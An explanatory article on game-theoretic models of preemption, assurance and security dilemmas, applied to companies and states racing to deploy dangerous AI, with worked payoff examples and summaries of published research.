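# Preemption games under incomplete information: why rivals keep racing after a technology becomes too dangerous to deploy

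## What a preemption game is

A preemption game is a game of timing in which moving first is better than moving second, so each player moves early for fear that a rival will move first. Economists use such games to explain why competing firms adopt a new technology sooner than a single firm would. The same reasoning applies to companies racing to build powerful artificial intelligence, but this technology may be dangerous to everyone, including the company that releases it. Past some level of danger, a company would release such a system only because it worried that another was about to. Whether the race stops at that point depends heavily on what each company knows about the others, which is usually not enough. Game theorists call this lack of knowledge incomplete information.

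### Some vocabulary

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and payoffs, numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) also uses. The police hold two suspects, and each can stay quiet or inform on the other. If both stay quiet, each gets a payoff of 2. If both inform, each gets 1. If only one informs, the informer gets 3 and the other gets 0.

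A best response is the action that gives a player the most, taking the other players' actions as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, informing is the best response both to a partner who keeps quiet (3 instead of 2) and to one who informs (1 instead of 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player is making a best response, so nobody gains by changing their action alone. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both to inform, although both would be better off if both kept quiet.

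Some games have several equilibria. In another of Osborne's examples, two players each choose B or C. They get 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, even though both choosing C is better for everyone, because a player who expects the other to choose B does best by choosing B too. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player randomizes, choosing B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. These probabilities make the two actions equally good for the other player.

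A dominated action does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Staying quiet is a dominated action in the prisoner's dilemma. Iterated dominance means deleting dominated actions, then deleting any that become dominated as a result, and so on. Suppose the second suspect is fond of the first, so that informing on him while he stays quiet is worth only 1 to her, and all other payoffs stay the same. She now has no dominated action, since she wants to do whatever he does. Staying quiet is still dominated for him, so she can rule out that he will do it. Staying quiet then gives her 0 and informing gives her 1, so both inform.

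Her reasoning works only if she knows his payoffs and trusts him to act on them. Longer chains of reasoning also require him to know that she knows, and so on, up to common knowledge. If she is unsure of his payoffs, the game has incomplete information. Game theorists usually model this by giving him several possible types, each a version of him with its own payoffs or beliefs. Suppose she thinks he is the self-seeking type just described with probability q, and otherwise a loyal type who always stays quiet. Staying quiet is then worth 2(1 − q) to her and informing is worth 1, so she stays quiet only if q is below one half.

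### Moving first and moving second

In *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, Riedel and Steg (2014) define a two-player timing game by what each player gets when the first move comes at time t. If only one player moves then, that player is the leader and gets L(t), while the other is the follower and gets F(t), which includes the value of the follower's best play from then on. If both move at once, each gets M(t). A player has a reason to preempt whenever L(t) is greater than F(t).

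The classic analysis is Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two firms can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time, and the first adopter gains more than the second because it has the technology to itself for a while. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, restates the model in terms of the leader's payoff, L, and the follower's payoff, F. Early on, the technology is so expensive that L is below F, and each firm would rather let the other go first. As the cost falls, L rises, crosses F at a date T1, and peaks later.

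A firm with a guaranteed right to go first would wait until going first was worth the most, but neither firm has that right. Suppose going second is worth 3 in any year, while going first is worth 1 in year one, 3 in year two, 5 in year three and 6 in year four. A firm that plans to move in year four can expect its rival to move in year three, since 5 is better than 3. The first firm can foresee this, so it has a reason to move even earlier. The undercutting stops at year two, when leading and following are both worth 3, because a firm that led in year one would get less than its follower. Each firm ends up with 3, and neither gets the extra 3 that the leader could have gained by waiting until year four.

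In equilibrium, one firm adopts at T1, as soon as the payoffs from leading and following are equal, and the other adopts at the later date that is best for a follower. Each firm is equally likely to go first, and neither cares whether it leads or follows. Fudenberg and Tirole call this equality of payoffs rent equalization.

There is a puzzle in this. At T1 the leader's payoff is still rising, so a firm that could count on even a short pause from its rival would take it. It moves only if hesitating means losing the lead at once. Yet the firms cannot both simply jump, because moving together is the worst outcome for each. Fudenberg and Tirole's solution treats time as an infinitely fine sequence of moments, at each of which a firm that still has a first-mover advantage to gain moves with probability

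α(t) = (L(t) − F(t)) / (L(t) − M(t)).

This is the probability that makes the other firm indifferent. If that firm tries to take the lead, it expects (1 − α)L + αM, because both firms may move at once. If it holds back, it gets F. Setting the two equal gives the formula. Steg shows that the result doesn't depend on this unusual device. With ordinary discrete dates there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and as the gaps between dates shrink, it converges to the outcome that Fudenberg and Tirole described.

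Fudenberg and Tirole found that payoffs need not equalize when there are more than two firms. They also found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms adopting together at a late date is an equilibrium. In Steg's notation, this requires the best payoff from joint adoption to be at least as high as the peak of L. A firm that adopts earlier then gets no more than it would have by waiting for the joint date, so a first-mover advantage does not by itself force a race. Steg (2018) points out in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* that a player who preempts also gives up what it could have gained later in the game, and if that is valuable enough, the players may be able to wait.

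In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the technology itself poses no danger to the firms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which advancing the technology can ruin every firm.

### Wars of attrition and surprise attacks

In a war of attrition, each player wants the other to move first. Steg's example is a market that may no longer support two firms. Each firm wants the other to leave so that it can earn a monopolist's profit, and each may lose money while both stay. Here F is at least as large as L, so each player has an incentive to hold out. In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, Stańczak and Struski (2026) explain that preemption rewards the leader, while attrition imposes losses on players who wait but rewards whoever outlasts the rival.

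The same technology can produce either a preemption game or a waiting game. Stańczak and Struski cite Hoppe's 2000 result that uncertainty about a technology's profitability turns a preemption game into a waiting game, because a follower can learn from the leader's experience. The chance to learn from the leader helps much less when the leader's failure would also destroy the follower.

Surprise attack is easier to confuse with preemption. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) studied two armed opponents who would both prefer peace. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may suspect that the other is about to, and that the other suspects him of the same. It seems these suspicions could reinforce each other until somebody fires.

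Schelling (1980) puts numbers on this in the chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that the paper became. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. If both attack, each gets 0. Since 1 is more than 0.5, a player who is sure that the other will hold back also holds back. Fudenberg and Tirole's firms differ mainly in that each would want to adopt at some date even without a rival. Schelling also notes that his players decide whether to shoot, not when.

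He then gives each player a known probability of attacking against its better judgement, whether through irrationality, by accident, or because its real payoffs differ from the stated ones. Write P for the rival's probability and h for the value of a successful lone attack. Holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so holding back is better as long as P is below 1 − h, which is 0.5 with these numbers. If both players have a probability of 0.2, choosing peace is worth 0.64 to each (allowing for a player's own lapses as well) and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If one player's probability rises to 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence. The unreliable player would still have chosen peace against an opponent who held back, but it can work out that this opponent will attack, so iterated dominance leads both players to war.

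In Schelling's model, if either of the original probabilities is over the limit, both sides attack for certain; otherwise, the chances of attack stay where they started. Fear of the other's fear therefore never produces a spiral in which the chance of attack rises gradually. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), this disappointed Schelling, who had wanted to explain gradual escalation. He moved on to a different model, in which each side keeps adjusting how sensitive its warning system is. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but gives more false alarms, so each side's precautions make an accidental attack on the other more likely.

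Schelling noted in a footnote that if an attempted surprise succeeds only with probability Q on either side, the limit on P in the simple game rises from 1 − h to 1 − Qh. With Q at one half, the players can tolerate a 75 percent chance of an irrational attack instead of 50 percent. A player may therefore do better by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the other, since that reduces both its own temptation to attack and the other's reason to fear it.

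### A running example

Rivals may race to release a dangerous technology both to win a prize, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's game, and out of fear, as in Schelling's. The following example separates the two motives. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real technology.

Two firms, A and B, each have a system that they can deploy or hold back. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. If both wait, each gets 0. Each deployment causes a disaster with probability p, the danger level, and in a disaster each firm loses D = 2, whichever of them caused it. If one firm deploys alone and avoids disaster, it gains W = 1 and the other firm loses S = 1. If both deploy, the two chances of disaster are independent, and if no disaster occurs, a fair coin toss determines which firm gains 1 and which loses 1.

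Suppose p = 0.25. A firm that deploys alone has a 75 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 25 percent chance of losing 2, so its expected payoff is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A firm that waits while the other deploys has a 75 percent chance of losing 1 and a 25 percent chance of losing 2, so its expected payoff is −0.75 − 0.5 = −1.25. If both deploy, both systems are safe with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the coin toss is then worth 0 on average. Each firm loses 2 with the remaining probability of 0.4375, so each has an expected payoff of −0.875. The table gives A's payoff first.

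| | B waits | B deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 0, 0 | −1.25, 0.25 |
| A deploys | 0.25, −1.25 | −0.875, −0.875 |

Riedel and Steg complain that modellers often toss a coin to decide who moves first, which removes the risk of players moving at the same moment, a central feature of these games. Here the coin only decides who gets the prize. Both systems are still deployed, and the second raises the chance of disaster from 25 percent to almost 44 percent.

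The example also models the race at a single moment. Deploying corresponds to moving first, and p represents the passage of time by rising as the technology becomes more powerful.

At p = 0.25 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by deploying than by waiting, whether B waits (0.25 against 0) or deploys (−0.875 against −1.25). The same holds for B, so waiting is a dominated action and the only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to deploy. Each firm then expects −0.875, whereas each would get 0 if both waited. Doubt about the rival does not affect either firm's choice at this danger level, because each would deploy even if it were certain that the other would wait. Fear of the rival determines the choice only at higher danger levels, between two thresholds that are 1/3 and 1/2 for these payoffs.

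## How rising danger changes the leader's incentive

People who call a technology "too dangerous to deploy" may mean that a firm would hold it back if its rival did the same, or that a firm would hold it back even if its rival were certain to deploy. In the running example, the first becomes true at the lower threshold, 1/3, and the second at the upper threshold, 1/2.

### Two thresholds

Suppose firm A is sure that firm B will wait. If A waits too, it gets 0. If A deploys, it gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so it expects (1 − p)W − pD. This is positive when the danger is low and falls to zero at

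p1 = W / (W + D).

With W = 1 and D = 2, p1 is 1/3. Above 1/3, A prefers to wait if B also waits. The loss from being beaten, S, doesn't affect this choice, because a rival that waits can't win.

Suppose A is sure that B will deploy. The earlier reasoning for p = 0.25 gives A an expected payoff of −(1 − p)S − pD if it waits and (1 − p)²(W − S)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²]D if it deploys too.

By joining in, A raises the chance of disaster by p(1 − p), but it no longer concedes the prize. Setting the two payoffs equal and dividing by 1 − p gives

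pD = S + (1 − p)(W − S)/2.

The left side is the loss from the extra danger, and the right side is the gain from contesting the prize. The solution is p2 = (W + S) / (2D + W − S), which is 1/2 for these payoffs. Above p2, A prefers to wait whatever B does.

The table gives A's payoffs at three danger levels. If both firms wait, each gets 0 at every level.

| Danger level | Only A deploys | Only B deploys | Both deploy | Type of game |
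| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.875 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.28 | Assurance game |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.68 | Waiting is dominant |

At p = 0.4, A loses 0.2 by deploying against a rival that waits, so the prize is no longer reason enough to deploy. But if B deploys, A does slightly better by deploying too (−1.28 rather than −1.4). Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria in which neither firm randomizes: both wait and get 0, or both deploy and get −1.28. The danger levels from p1 to p2 form the assurance zone, where each firm wants to do what its rival does, and even a little doubt about the rival may keep the race going.

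At p = 0.6, deploying is a dominated action, so neither firm needs to trust the other to hold back. If B deploys, waiting still leaves A with a terrible payoff of −1.6, but deploying a second dangerous system would make it worse.

The assurance zone exists only because losing hurts enough to keep p2 above p1. If S were 0, p2 would fall to 1/5, below p1. At danger levels between 1/5 and 1/3, each firm would then want to do the opposite of its rival, deploying if the other waited and waiting if the other deployed.

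*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds similar regions in a model where two firms can speed up or pause at any time. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is intermediate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high.

If the firms in the running example cared about their combined payoff, they would never deploy, even below both thresholds. One firm's gain from winning is the other's loss, so together they gain nothing from a deployment and lose 4 in a disaster. Below p1 they deploy anyway, because each wants the prize and ignores the harm to the other.

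Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competing for the prize from the effect of labs neglecting the harm they could do to one another. In the model, three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. Removing only the contest for the prize would achieve over 90 percent of that reduction in probability.

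The split is uncertain, partly because it depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the neglected harm first lowers the contest's share, which is 65 percent when averaged over the two orders. The share falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. Gan also assumed the labs' racing speed and made the contest strong enough to produce it, because impatience and the neglected harm could not explain labs going that fast.

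### When a second deployment adds no risk

The second threshold depends on the running example's assumption that the two chances of disaster are independent. Under that assumption, a firm that deploys after its rival makes a disaster more likely. But if both firms built their systems in the same way, and any fatal flaw in one is also in the other, the chance of disaster is p whether one firm deploys or both do.

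If B deploys, A now expects −(1 − p)S − pD from waiting and (1 − p)(W − S)/2 − pD from deploying. The disaster term, −pD, is the same in both, so deploying is better by (1 − p)(W + S)/2, which is positive unless disaster is certain. At p = 0.6, A gets −1.6 by waiting and −1.2 by deploying. Even at p = 0.99, A should deploy if it is sure that B will.

The first threshold stays at 1/3 because it concerns a firm deploying alone. The second threshold, p2, no longer exists, so the assurance zone runs from 1/3 to certain disaster, and greater danger can no longer end the race by making waiting the dominant strategy.

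Partly similar systems fall in between. A second deployment then adds kp(1 − p) to the risk, where p(1 − p) is the extra risk in the independent case and k is between 0 and 1. For the payoffs in the running example, the second threshold, p2, is 1/(2k). If k is 3/4, p2 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If k is 1/2 or less, a firm whose rival is sure to deploy would deploy too at any danger level short of certainty.

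Similar systems may therefore make a race harder to stop. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about the timing of deployment: a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, and this is more likely when competing technologies are more closely correlated.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory of the race on the cancellation. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and the follower receives a share s of that value. If the system is unsafe, each state loses D. The leader also pays a cost I to deploy. Their payoffs are

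L = (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = sπV − (1 − π)D.

Only one system is ever deployed, so the world runs the risk once, and the loss from disaster is the same for both states. As in other preemption games, Tan looks for the point at which leading becomes as good as following. Setting L equal to F removes D, and the value at which a state deploys is

V_P = I / [(1 − 2s)π].

He then asks when deployment is worthwhile in itself, meaning that L is above zero. This requires V to exceed

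V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − s)π].

Tan calls the range between V_P and V_S the suicide region. A state in this range expects to lose by deploying, but expects to lose more by letting its rival go first. If deployment costs 1, the system has an even chance of being safe, each state loses 10 in a disaster, and the follower gets no share of the prize, then V_P is 2 and V_S is 12. If each state loses 20 in a disaster instead, V_S rises to 22 but V_P stays at 2, so the greater danger widens the suicide region without delaying deployment.

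Danger can speed up deployment if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival). The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, grows with the size of the disaster. In the same example, with D at 10, a state that gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 percent would deploy once V reached 1 instead of 2, because it believes that deploying first makes a disaster less likely.

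This is why Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten rivals into slowing down. He proposes changes that affect the leader and the follower differently. One is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. The deposit would have to be twice D to make the leader act in both states' interest, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much. Another is to share the prize with the follower. As the follower's share approaches one half, V_P goes to infinity, because there is nothing left to gain by going first.

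### Is the rival's deployment a given?

Tan's algebra shows that danger does not deter a state from leading if the alternative is following, but it leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. At V = 5 in the example above, leading is worth −3.5 and following is worth −5, so a state deploys if it thinks its rival is about to. If both hold back, each gets 0, so a state that is confident its rival will hold back should wait. Joint waiting is therefore also an equilibrium in a simple version of the game where each state either deploys or holds back, which makes the suicide region an assurance zone with no upper limit on the danger.

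Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates the same point. In a nuclear standoff, he argues, a state that holds back survives, so the follower's payoff is about zero and the threshold for a first strike rises with D. His formula for this threshold is identical to V_S when the follower gets no share. Danger deters in the nuclear case but not in the technology race because he assumes the rival responds differently when a state holds back.

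Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That may be true of a state that has committed itself irrevocably, but a rival that is racing now could still stop, particularly if it is racing only out of fear. Tan seems to allow for this when he discusses monitoring, where he expects a leader to resume weighing costs and benefits once it can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy. He also says that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in an assurance game the payoffs already favour a pause if each side can trust the other to keep to it.

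A better argument for his pessimism applies when both states know the prize will grow until deploying is worthwhile even without a rival. The states then begin undercutting each other again, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, working back from the date when deploying becomes worthwhile. Joint waiting is safer when the danger grows as fast as the prize, because neither state can foresee such a date.

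In the passage on acceleration, Tan distinguishes his model from the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. In the RAND model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. They are equally likely to be first if they move at the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's probability of being first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

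A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs a shared loss c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, if c is larger. Suppose being first is worth A = 10, being second is worth B = 2, and a cautious country has a 25 percent chance of beating an accelerating one (x = 0.25). Accelerating alone then adds 2 to the expected prize, so mutual caution is an equilibrium if the shared loss is above 2.

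The cost cancels here too, because once one country has accelerated, both will incur c whatever the second country does. The second should therefore accelerate as well, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues, however, don't assume that either country has accelerated yet. They note as a limitation that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the extra risk were large enough, their model would have a second threshold like p2.

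### Restraint when the rival keeps racing

A second threshold can exist even when a second racer adds no separate risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states that can either race towards artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or pause to make it safe. Only the winner's system creates risk, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused.

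In this model a pause slows a state down but doesn't take it out of the contest. According to the paper's formulas, when the two states are evenly matched and speed matters a great deal, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18 percent chance of winning, whereas Tan's follower has none. That gives the world some chance of a safe winner, so pausing is worth something even against a determined rival.

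Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from a catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. By their formulas, when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and the harm is below about 1.6, each races even if the other would pause. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless. These thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the outcome depends less on speed, because the states are more uncertain about how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. Racing is then less likely to bring a win, so less harm is enough to make a state willing to pause if the other does, or to pause regardless.

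The paper's names for these three situations are Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning without cutting corners, but the follower races because it has little hope of winning otherwise. With a lead of 0.2 on the paper's scale, this happens when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning. Danger high enough to stop the leader may therefore not stop the follower. The running example doesn't cover this case because its two firms are identical.

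Having many competitors may also lead firms to race at a loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

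Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so if the others are racing, it may as well try to win. As before, the harm cancels out of the firm's decision, on the assumption that its rivals are already racing. But the researchers expect that if one firm could convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors would slow down too. Gan is less hopeful about acting alone, because when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way.

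### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

People who argue that nobody can stop the AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would probably be very unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other might do so first. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds a safe system. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

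*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both and replies with a simple model. If neither side builds, nothing happens. If one or both build, one side wins, but with some probability it loses control of the AI, which ruins everyone. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when that probability reaches W / (W + D), the same threshold as in the running example. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough. Ash's 50 percent is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which is Ash's main worry.

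This is a good answer to the claim that each side would want to build regardless of what the other did, but a weaker one to Ash's fear of a secret project. In the post's model, the world runs the risk only once, so a country that is certain its rival is building should build too, at any danger level short of certain doom. Ash's 50 percent is therefore too low in that case. A reply below the post notes that this changes if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, because pausing would then be dominant above some level of risk. The post's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, so he and Ash disagree less than the title suggests.

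They still disagree about whether the danger has passed p1, which depends on what they value as well as on probabilities. One commenter on the post suggests that winning could be worth more to the people in charge than the argument allows. If they expect superintelligence to cure ageing, building it soon may determine whether they die of old age or live almost indefinitely. In the running example, raising the value of winning from 1 to 2 would raise p1 from 1/3 to 1/2, so two leaders who agree about the technology could still have different incentives.

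In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premises to try to avoid settling the probabilities. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. But a system able to overpower the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and rivals might go to war to stop a state from building it. Even a successful project would give a few people enormous power within their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint, so the problem is whether they can trust each other. Their argument holds only if these dangers are large compared with the prize. A state that thought it could control the system and avoid a war might accept their premises and still want to build it.

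The starting point matters less if the danger keeps accumulating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes. But cooperation can become possible when Root includes existential risks that build up over time.

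A trust problem can still end in a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. The United States therefore builds, because holding back seems twice as likely to end in disaster, although it would hold back if it were sure that China would too.

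## How doubt about a rival keeps the leader racing

In the assurance zone, a firm that would rather wait may deploy because it doubts that its rival will wait, as in Katzke and Futerman's example of the United States. How much doubt it takes to keep the firm racing depends on how dangerous the technology has become.

### How much doubt a firm can tolerate

Suppose the danger level in the running example is between 1/3 and 1/2, and firm A thinks that B will deploy with probability q. If B is going to wait, A gets 0 by waiting and (1 − p) − 2p by deploying, so waiting is better by

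3p − 1.

If B is going to deploy, A gets −(1 + p) by waiting and −2[1 − (1 − p)²] by deploying too, so waiting is worse by

(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

A should wait as long as (1 − q)(3p − 1) is at least q(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Solving for q gives A's tolerable doubt, the highest probability that B deploys at which waiting is still the better choice:

q* = (3p − 1) / (2p²).

| Danger level | Gain from waiting if B waits | Loss from waiting if B deploys | Tolerable doubt, q* |
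| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.195 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.055 | 0.86 |

Just above the first threshold, A gains almost nothing from mutual restraint and loses a lot if B beats it, so even a little doubt about B is enough to keep A racing. As the danger rises, A loses more from a needless deployment and gains less from joining a race, so it takes more doubt to keep it racing.

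The same formula shows when a firm with a fixed level of doubt will stop. A races until p is about 0.350 if q is 0.2, and until p is about 0.382 if q is 0.5. If A had no doubt, it would stop at 0.333, and the difference is the delay that doubt causes.

These delays are short because a second deployment in the running example adds a lot of danger. If the two systems share every fatal flaw, the loss from waiting while a rival deploys rises to 1 − p, and tolerable doubt is (3p − 1)/(2p). A firm then races until the danger reaches 0.5 if its q is 0.5, and until the danger reaches 0.83 if its q is 0.9.

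Tolerable doubt also depends on S, the loss from being beaten. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that fear of being exploited drives distrust between states more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today may leave a joint stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he trusts his companions. In the running example, raising S from 1 to 2 leaves the first threshold at 1/3 but cuts tolerable doubt at p = 0.4 from 63 percent to 27 percent. Lowering S to 0.5 makes the two thresholds equal, so there is no assurance zone and doubt never matters.

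In Jervis's example of the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two camps could have agreed on the probability of a Soviet bomb and still disagreed about whether to start the programme.

### Where the doubt comes from

B might deploy because it values winning more than A does. If winning is worth 2 to B instead of 1, then at p = 0.4 B gains 0.4 by deploying alone, so it would deploy even if it were sure A would wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

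B might instead want the prize no more than A does but think the danger is smaller. If A puts the danger at 0.4 and B puts it at 0.3, B is still below its first threshold and will deploy regardless of what A does. A can't distinguish this rival from one that wants to win more. But evidence about the technology might change B's mind if B only thinks the danger is smaller, while a rival that wants to win more could accept all the evidence and still deploy.

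B could also be irrational, or deploy by mistake. Jervis points out that a hunter may fail to understand the situation or may be unable to control himself when he sees a rabbit. A 5 percent chance of an accidental release affects A's decision exactly as a 5 percent chance of a deliberate one does, and assurances about B's intentions don't remove the risk of an accident. Those assurances also may not last. Jervis adds that leaders content with the present situation cannot bind their successors, so a state has to consider who might be in charge later.

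Finally, B might be as cautious as A but doubt A in turn.

### Two cautious firms that race

Suppose that p = 0.35 and both firms are cautious, meaning that each would wait if it were sure the other would. Neither knows that the other is cautious, and each thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its rival is reckless and will deploy whatever happens. Even if A assumes that a cautious B would wait, waiting is worth −0.338 to A and deploying is worth −0.326. B makes the same calculation, so both deploy. The chance of disaster is then 58 percent, and each firm's expected payoff is −1.155, compared with 0 if both had waited.

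Both firms can deploy even when each thinks the other is unlikely to be reckless. Suppose A puts the chance that B is reckless at only 10 percent, well below the tolerable doubt of 20 percent. But A also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a cautious B would deploy out of fear of A. The total probability that B deploys is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is above 20 percent, so A deploys. If B reasons the same way, it deploys too, and each firm was right to worry that the other would deploy out of fear.

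Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive a general version of the limit on doubt for two players, each of whom may be a "bad" type that always acts aggressively. They stress that peace requires trust on both sides. Like Schelling's unreliable player, a firm that knows it is distrusted expects its rival to deploy and so deploys too, even if it never doubted the rival's character. To stop the race, a firm therefore has to be satisfied that its rival is cautious and convince the rival that it is cautious too.

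Even if each firm's doubt about the other is below the limit, both may still deploy, because joint deployment remains an equilibrium, as in any assurance game. For both to wait, each must also expect the other to choose to wait.

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model two states that receive slightly different information about whether attacking is advantageous. Each can be certain that the other is trustworthy, and certain that the other is certain of this, yet the two can still fail to cooperate because of doubts further along this chain of beliefs. Small differences in information are enough to sustain those doubts.

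### Distrust between states that want security

States also frighten each other by trying to protect themselves, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. He notes that Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast, trade or colonies.

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that spirals of suspicion can arise without bias. In its model of an arms race, each state is unsure whether the other is greedy or merely wants security, and unsure what the other believes about it. Greedy states are more likely to build weapons, so a state that sees its rival building should rationally become more afraid, even though a state that only wants security might have built them out of fear.

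The same logic lets a state reassure its rival by not building. Kydd found that weak states, and states with especially much to lose from an arms race or a war, are the most likely to do this. The restraint must be risky enough to keep a greedy state from copying it, but not so risky that a state seeking security would reject it. In a later book, Kydd explained the end of the Cold War partly in this way, arguing that Gorbachev's unilateral withdrawals from Europe were persuasive because an expansionist leader would not have made them.

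A state may also need to reassure its rival about what it would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and privately knows whether it would use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival may attack first if it fears that the state would. In the running example, a firm that trusted its rival to behave well after winning would have a smaller S, so it could tolerate more doubt about whether the rival would deploy.

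Restraint is much easier to start if the rival can see it before choosing. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sequential version of the game, a cautious second player copies the first player's choice. If firm A moves first at p = 0.35 and B sees its choice perfectly, deploying gives A −1.155 against either kind of rival, since even a cautious B will deploy too. Waiting gives A 0 against a cautious rival and −1.35 against a reckless one. A should therefore wait unless it thinks B is at least 86 percent likely to be reckless, compared with 20 percent when they choose at the same time. This calculation assumes that A's choice is final, but a firm that holds a system back today can usually release it next month, so its restraint may not reassure B for long.

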